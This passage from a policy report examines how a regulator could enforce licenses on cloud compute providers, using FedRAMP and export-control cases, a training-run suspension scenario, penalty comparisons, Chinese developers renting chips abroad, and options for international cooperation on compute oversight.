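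### From a correction plan to revocation

FedRAMP's mildest sanction is a correction plan, in which a company explains how it will fix a fault and by when. FedRAMP can also give a company a negative rating in its public Marketplace, demand extra reports, or require advance approval of major changes (FedRAMP, 2026). Suspension and revocation are more severe. Marketplace pages now show whether a service is "In Remediation" or under a correction plan.

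In July 2026, FedRAMP used several of these sanctions to enforce a basic requirement that every certified service keep a working security email address. In 2025, urgent messages about a possible attack on Cisco equipment had failed to reach many cloud companies because nobody was monitoring their inboxes. FedRAMP then introduced the requirement and began testing the addresses each quarter.

FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reported that 80% of services answered an earlier test. In July, when failure first had immediate consequences, all but 10 of 662 answered. The threat of revocation probably explains much of the improvement, but companies also had practice, and FedRAMP sent several reminders and asked agencies to contact those that had not replied.

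On July 22, FedRAMP (2026) publicly named the ten services, which included products from Accenture Federal Services, Aruba Networks and Forcepoint. Each company had until August 4 to submit a correction plan and until August 31 to carry it out. If a company sent no plan, FedRAMP would revoke the service's certification on August 5. Companies that had answered late also had to submit plans, but FedRAMP told only the agencies who they were. In its public notices up to December 1, FedRAMP didn't announce what happened to the ten services.

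This was milder than FedRAMP's original proposal, which would have suspended such services from the Marketplace immediately for at least 30 days. FedRAMP also softened a rule requiring companies to publish guidance on secure settings. Coalfire's *Navigating FedRAMP Rev 5 BIRs in 2026* lists public notice on March 1, revocation on May 1, and, on July 1, removal from the Marketplace with a three-month ban. FedRAMP's later timetable set a grace period until July 1. FedRAMP's general policy is now to revoke certification with public notice and take "no other punitive action". A company can regain its certification by showing that it follows the rules.

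Revocation is therefore a real threat to a company that ignores FedRAMP completely. The July case is weak evidence of how FedRAMP would treat a company that answers every email but has poor security. None of the ten services belonged to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose certifications would be much harder to revoke.

### Fines, settlements and prosecution

FedRAMP does not impose fines, but the Justice Department can sue under the False Claims Act. The law lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for government money. Whistleblowers can start a case and receive a share of the money recovered.

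In 2023 Verizon's business arm agreed to pay about $4.1 million over a service that gave agencies secure internet connections but did not fully meet the required security standards. Verizon had reported the problem itself. In 2025 a cloud customer, the defense contractor MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million, partly because it had let an outside company host its email without making sure the host met a standard equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate.

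These sums are small for a large provider. A cluster of 32,500 H100s rented at $2 per chip-hour earns $4.6 million in about three days. The act also applies only where government money is involved, so it would not cover a provider with purely commercial customers. A licensing law would need its own fines, which should increase with the provider's capacity.

Prosecution is rarer. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of the former Accenture employee accused of hiding a system's faults from assessors. The charges, which include fraud and obstructing a federal audit, concern statements about the system's compliance with FedRAMP. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which told ProPublica that it "proactively brought this matter to the government's attention".

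The alleged conduct dates from 2020 and 2021, so the indictment came about four years later. A criminal case may deter other managers from lying to an assessor, but it is far too slow to protect anything on the machines. A licensing law would probably not need a new crime for this, since knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is already illegal.

BIS can impose more severe penalties. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. For the $4.3 million rental in the earlier example, the maximum would be about $8.6 million. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports, which for a foreign provider would mean no new Nvidia chips.

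In 2021, the German software company SAP agreed to pay more than $8 million to the Justice, Commerce and Treasury Departments in one of the few export-control cases involving cloud services. Users in Iran had downloaded its software and had access to cloud services run by companies that SAP had bought. SAP had been warned in its own audits that those companies had weak export controls. BIS has imposed its bigger penalties on manufacturers. Seagate, for example, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. These cases show that BIS will punish a large company, but they leave unclear how it would treat one that rents out AI chips.

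### Why withdrawal is hard

Withdrawing a license also harms the provider's customers. FedRAMP warns companies that cancelling a certification has "severe negative consequences" for the agencies that use the service, and asks for at least 120 days' notice. FedRAMP approved GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts, largely because it feared such consequences.

AI compute may be even harder to replace than email. SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic covered about 325,000 GPUs, and no other company is likely to have that many idle. If SpaceX lost its license, Anthropic might have to ration its services for months. Smaller customers could move more easily, but thousands of them looking for chips in the same week would push up prices.

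Withdrawal may also be impossible to reverse. Many neoclouds repay their loans from rental income, so three months without it might bankrupt one before it had fixed the fault. The regulator would then have removed a competitor from a market with few large sellers.

The largest providers have the least reason to fear losing their licenses. A regulator can reduce this problem in advance by requiring each provider to keep a plan for moving its customers elsewhere, and by not letting a provider with unresolved faults grow. Some very large customers would still have nowhere to go, so the regulator also needs penalties that don't require moving them.

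### Suspending a provider during a training run

Suppose a developer is 60 days into a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, on 32,500 H100s at one data center. An auditor discovers that, through no fault of the developer, a maintenance contractor's unvetted staff can copy files from the machines that hold the model weights.

FedRAMP's July timetable would be too slow here, because it gave companies 40 days to carry out their correction plans and this training run will finish in 30. The regulator should first order the provider to cut off the contractor that day, which removes the main danger while the training continues. A suspension makes sense if the provider refuses or cannot tell whether somebody has already broken in.

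Before an agency suspends a license, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to give the provider written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An immediate risk of model weights being stolen would probably qualify, but a late quarterly report would not. The agency should also notify the developer, which may know better than the provider how to stop the job safely.

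The developer will lose little progress. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. If the developer saves one every hour, a sudden stop wastes at most 32,500 chip-hours, or $65,000 of rental. Restarting such a large job can still take days.

Moving the checkpoint is quick if the license allows it. A trillion-parameter model's checkpoint may take up about 14 × 10^12 bytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in just over three hours. But the model license limits the traffic leaving machines that hold weights. At 63,000 bytes a second, the rate at which a thief would need six months to copy the weights alone, the transfer would take seven years. The license should therefore include an emergency procedure for the regulator to lift the limit for one encrypted transfer to a named destination while an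 inspector watches.

Finding new chips is the hard part. The remaining 30 days of work come to 975,000 chip-days, so if another licensed provider can spare only 10,000 H100s, the run will need about 98 more days. The developer could use a different kind of chip, such as Google's, but might have to rewrite and retest much of its software first. If no licensed provider has room, the regulator might reasonably let the run finish where it is, with its own inspectors controlling access to the machines.

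The provider should be able to appeal within days to someone not involved in the decision. A suspension for a security danger should stay in force during the appeal, but one for a paperwork fault should not. In the meantime, the regulator should forbid the provider from using the idle chips to train its own models.

The provider loses $1.56 million in rent for each day the cluster stands idle, or $46.8 million over the 30 days. The developer stops paying rent but faces a delay and possibly a higher price elsewhere. If it finds 32,500 other chips at $3 an hour each, the rest of the run will cost an extra $23.4 million. Cloud contracts usually limit what a customer can claim, so an innocent developer would probably pay most of this itself. The law could require a provider to cover the cost of the move when it is at fault, and to hold insurance or a bond for this purpose. If the regulator made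 a mistake, the government should pay, because otherwise officials would have little reason to check their evidence carefully.

If the developer has broken the law, for example by hiding its ultimate parent company, the provider should instead stop the job at once and keep the checkpoint. Neither side should be able to use the checkpoint until the case is over.

### Penalties that a regulator could afford to use

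The table below compares penalties for a provider that rents out 32,500 H100s at four sites for $2 per chip-hour and is about to open a fifth site with 10,000 more.

| Penalty | Rent the provider loses per month | Effect on existing customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | None | None | Equals about 15 hours of rent |
| Ban on new customers | Depends on how many contracts are ending | None; they may get better prices | Hardly affects a provider with a few long contracts |
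| Cap on capacity | $14.6 million | They cannot expand there | Does not affect a provider that isn't growing |
| Suspension of a site with 3,250 chips | $4.7 million | Those at the site must move | The fault may affect every site |
| Suspension of the whole license | $47.5 million | All must move | The regulator may not dare to use it |

Banking regulators have limited a bank's growth or its new business without withdrawing its license. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Customers kept their accounts, and the cap lasted until June 2025. In April 2024, India's central bank stopped Kotak Mahindra Bank from signing up new customers online and issuing new credit cards because of weaknesses in its computer systems. It lifted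 the ban in February 2025.

The Wells Fargo case suggests that a regulator can keep a growth cap in place for years, but that a cap doesn't always bring quick results. A cap would probably hurt a neocloud sooner than it hurt the bank, because neoclouds have to keep growing to satisfy their lenders. For the same reason, the regulator should be ready to lift the cap within days once an auditor confirms that the provider has fixed the problem.

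A cap on capacity is probably the best penalty for serious faults that do not require an immediate shutdown. The regulator can check compliance from the chip ledger and the manufacturers' sales records. The cap should be in aggregate TPP, so that the provider cannot get around it by installing faster chips. Neither a cap nor a ban on new customers would much affect a provider with long contracts and no plans to grow, so the regulator would need to charge that provider a daily fine that is large compared with its rent. A fine of 10% of rent would be about $156,000 a day for the provider in the table.

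## Providers and customers beyond the reach of a national scheme

A customer that a licensed provider turns away may be able to rent computing power in another country, buy its own chips, or use chips from a maker outside US control. Chinese AI developers have tried all three since the United States began restricting chip exports in 2022. Their experience is the best available evidence of how much a national scheme misses.

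### Renting abroad before the November rule

By January 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google, according to the analyst Dylan Patel in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Engineers from one Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia to develop models there and take them home, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025).

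ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented overseas chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. It puts their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models at about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, or about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The estimate is rough, since ChinaTalk's April model had put the rented share of all Chinese compute above a third.

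Three data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. An inspector could visit all three in a week. Epoch AI's count probably leaves out smaller rentals elsewhere.

Chinese companies may have trained some of the country's best models on rented chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that the Beijing company Moonshot had used Nvidia servers in Thailand to train its Kimi K3 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

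Moonshot has also looked for chips in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a CNBC report that Moonshot was negotiating with at least one data center for clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs, mainly to run finished models. A cluster of 8,000 B200s would have an aggregate TPP of 288 million, 24 times the limit in the November rule. The rule applies to American chips anywhere outside the United States, so Moonshot would still be subject to it if it moved from Indonesia to Europe.

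Customers might escape a national scheme by hiding who they are. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times, describes Chinese companies exploring data centers in Europe and the United States through local entities with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the Journal that this was risky and that clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find.

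### What has happened since

Within days of BIS announcing the rule on November 16, Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia. It had wanted the chips badly enough to agree to pay about half the price (about $75 million) in advance, when 15% ($22.5 million) is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026).

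Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The same person said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall and thought Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

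This is one anonymous source's account of a worst case. The rule is also only one cause of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which has slowed both Moonshot and its rival Z.AI. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. The rule took effect on November 19, so it can't explain much of the delay so far, but it could push the release into 2027.

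ChinaTalk estimated how much the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, so stopping half would delay them by five or six months. ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in the capabilities of Chinese models, because Chinese developers can still learn from American models or steal them.

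Nobody knows what share the rule will stop. Much depends on the exception for recommender systems. The company DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of those chips were used to recommend videos, they could keep running without a license.

### Buying chips and making them

Chinese companies also tried to build their own overseas data centers. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s to put in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, almost as much compute as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Smugglers have supplied enough chips for several large clusters inside China, but insiders told the Wall Street Journal that this supply fell far short of demand.

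Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips and planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026. US controls on chip-making equipment limit how many it can make. One of its biggest installations, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. But people familiar with the matter told a newspaper that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If that works, it will be strong evidence that a developer can train a frontier model without Nvidia.

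The US government claims some control over Huawei's chips too. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US law, because BIS presumes their makers used American technology or equipment. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the warning covered financing and storing the chips as well as selling them. The warning may deter a provider in Malaysia that also wants to buy from Nvidia, but it can do little about a data center in Inner Mongolia.

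### How operators and governments have responded

The November rule reaches foreign data centers through the American chips they already have or hope to buy. So far, suppliers and banks have done more than BIS to enforce it. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Some bankers stopped about $500 million in credit for Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to rent chips to ByteDance.

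The halt appears to cover every buyer in those countries, including those with no Chinese customers. One cloud executive complained of "sheer chaos in the region" because nobody knew how to apply for a license as the 90-day deadline approached. Lin (2026) reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS issued guidance on December 1, when 12 of the 90 days had already passed.

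Singapore has offered the US limited help. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it could facilitate US checks on how companies there use advanced AI chips, but that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026). His government is also asking Washington for "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips without a license but local companies cannot.

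Malaysia has more at stake, because data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rule. After the US government put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist on November 24, his ministry arranged for operators to be told not to serve them.

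Washington can also put pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect Chinese interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

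### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, but it had no rule for chips that stay in the country and serve foreign customers. When reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary on November 12, 2026, Johari said he could not see what law would justify an investigation if the company used the chips in its own data centers (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Within a week, Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

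The same day, Johari announced a plan to make data centers disclose their GPU imports, electricity use, location, operators and largest customers. The government would monitor data centers for as long as they operate, not only when it approves them. Operators would also pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, so a site that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for 100. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that this charge would make it more expensive to pretend that smuggled chips are running in Malaysia.

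Power figures can expose a large fraud but not a small one. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 B200s, which are rated at 10 megawatts in total. If the chips draw only 2 megawatts, most of them are idle or somewhere else. If they draw 9, the operator may have sold 1,000 of them or may be running all 10,000 a little below their rating. Those 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of 36 million, three times the US limit. Malaysia would need serial numbers and site visits to tell the difference, and Johari has not said whether the law will require either.

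The disclosure duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). It is unclear whether that includes Huawei's chips, which BIS presumes are under its controls but Malaysia may not treat that way. The ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Some operators may not have them either, because a company that rents out only space and power often doesn't know who uses the machines. A related data center bill should reach Parliament in 2027, well after the US licensing deadline in February.

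### What other governments require

Most governments that regulate cloud providers want them to resist attacks and report incidents. Fewer make them find out who their customers are.

| Jurisdiction | Security rules | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Under the NIS2 directive, cloud and data center companies must manage security risks and give warning of a serious incident within 24 hours | No general duty beyond enforcing sanctions |
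| United Kingdom | Rules from 2018 require cloud companies to secure their services and report serious incidents; a bill introduced in November 2025 extends similar duties to data centers of 1 megawatt or more | No general duty beyond enforcing sanctions |
| China | Data center and cloud companies need a telecommunications license and must meet graded security standards | Providers register customers under their real names |
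| India | Providers must report incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days | Providers must verify names and addresses, and record the customer's ownership and purpose |

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but not on the providers that rent them computing power. A European provider could rent out enough chips to train such a model without asking who owned the customer, unless its American chips brought it under the November rule. EU data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year, so European regulators already have some of the information that Malaysia wants.

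China shows that a government can license cloud companies on a large scale. Its licenses control who may run a telecommunications business, and real-name registration helps the state trace what people do online. But a foreign government cannot use either one to find out whether a Chinese developer is training a dangerous model.

India's customer checks, which date from 2022, are the closest of the four to the model license. Providers must keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves. But the checks apply to rentals of any size, even a single small server, and they do not specify how far up a chain of ownership the provider must look.

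India's rules also caused some companies to leave. ExpressVPN, which hides its customers' internet addresses, removed its Indian servers in June 2022 and began supplying Indian addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain, so Indian customers could use the service much as before. A large AI data center is far harder to move than a few servers, but its customers can more easily switch to one in another country.

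### The dispute over displacement

Supporters of the US rule argue that China has no good substitute for American technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive 61% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, and Nvidia's chips are in most of the data centers that Chinese developers want to rent. The consultant Paul Triolo says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that Chinese developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia, and that Chinese chipmakers have not kept up with demand. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the rule long overdue but says its effect depends entirely on enforcement.

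Critics expect American companies to lose sales. *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*, on a German investment site, quotes a UBS analyst who thinks export controls could put up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue at risk. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on November 17, so 10% would be about $11.6 billion a quarter. That is less than the growth Nvidia expects next quarter. After BIS announced the rule, Nvidia forecast revenue of at least $130 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B*. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can probably sell elsewhere most of what it doesn't ship to Southeast Asia.

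The data centers' owners and lenders cannot switch so easily. HeadTopics reports that Bloomberg counted about $49 billion of loans against data centers in the region over three years. Repayment of some of those loans depends on rent from Chinese tenants. These losses fall on people in friendly countries who mostly broke no law, which is the strongest reason to expect resentment. Exempting American-owned companies from the five-country license requirement makes the resentment worse, because the exemption looks like protection for Amazon and Microsoft.

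The third objection is that the rule will help Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that they "have the whole Chinese market" now. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that China should stay dependent on American chips. Supporters of the rule reply that China's government decided years ago to replace those chips, regardless of US policy.

The evidence mostly favors the supporters in the short run. Beijing has blocked imports of the H200 even though Washington allows some sales, so it was already giving up Nvidia chips to protect its own industry. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, and more customers will not give it better chip-making equipment. The critics have a better case in the longer run. Every developer that moves to Huawei's chips writes software for them and finds their faults, which makes the chips easier for the next developer to use.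 DeepSeek had started this before the rule. Triolo thinks Chinese supply could improve from 2027, and analysts who spoke to Lin expect Huawei to fill part of the gap that year while the leading American models pull further ahead.

Fewer customers could avoid a domestic safety license, at least at first. ChinaTalk cites a forecast of 56 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States by the end of 2026, while SemiAnalysis had expected Chinese hyperscalers to be leasing nearly 4 gigawatts overseas by 2029. An American developer that wanted to rent tens of thousands of chips from a provider that doesn't vet its customers would struggle to find them abroad and would have to wait. This will become easier as other countries build more data centers, which is a reason for the United States to negotiate common rules soon.

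### Recognizing other countries' licenses

The least ambitious form of cooperation is mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the other's certificates. A provider in Japan could then show an American regulator its Japanese security assessment instead of paying for a second one. Mutual recognition would also meet Singapore's request for trusted access if BIS waived the license requirement for data centers with a recognized certificate.

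Such agreements can take a long time. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not accept the inspectors of every EU country until 2019. They also work best for modest standards. About 30 countries recognize each other's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, but in 2014 they stopped automatically recognizing many of the more demanding ones. A standard for protecting model weights from state-backed hackers would also be demanding.

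Recognition also lets a provider apply in whichever country is most lenient. A shared minimum standard would reduce this problem. Governments could agree that every provider above 51 million aggregate TPP must identify each large customer's ultimate parent company, keep usage records for five years and admit inspectors. Each country could still require more.

Banking has had a standard like this since 1990. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering, sends experts from member countries to assess how well other countries follow them, and publishes a "grey list" of those that fall short. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the list reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP. Governments could use a similar list for compute to warn chip suppliers and lenders about a country without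 banning all sales to it.

A country can pass the right laws and not enforce them. When Findley and his colleagues posed as customers seeking shell companies, firms in tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries did. A compute standard would need the same kind of test, with officials from one country posing as customers in another.

The most far-reaching option would be an international inspectorate whose staff could enter data centers in any member country, count chips and compare usage records, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material. Staffing it would be relatively easy. At the rate assumed earlier for national audits, auditing 150 providers worldwide would need only about 100 inspectors.

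Getting permission would be much harder. The United States and China would each have to admit foreign inspectors to the data centers where their companies train their best models. Chinese law forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval, and EU law requires cloud providers to guard against unlawful access by foreign governments. A treaty could remove both legal obstacles, but neither the United States nor China has much reason to sign one while each hopes to get ahead.

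Allied governments could start with joint inspections. Singapore has said it would help American officials check chips there. If Singaporean inspectors joined them, and could inspect a site in Virginia in return, each country would learn whether it trusted the other's work before agreeing to rely on it.
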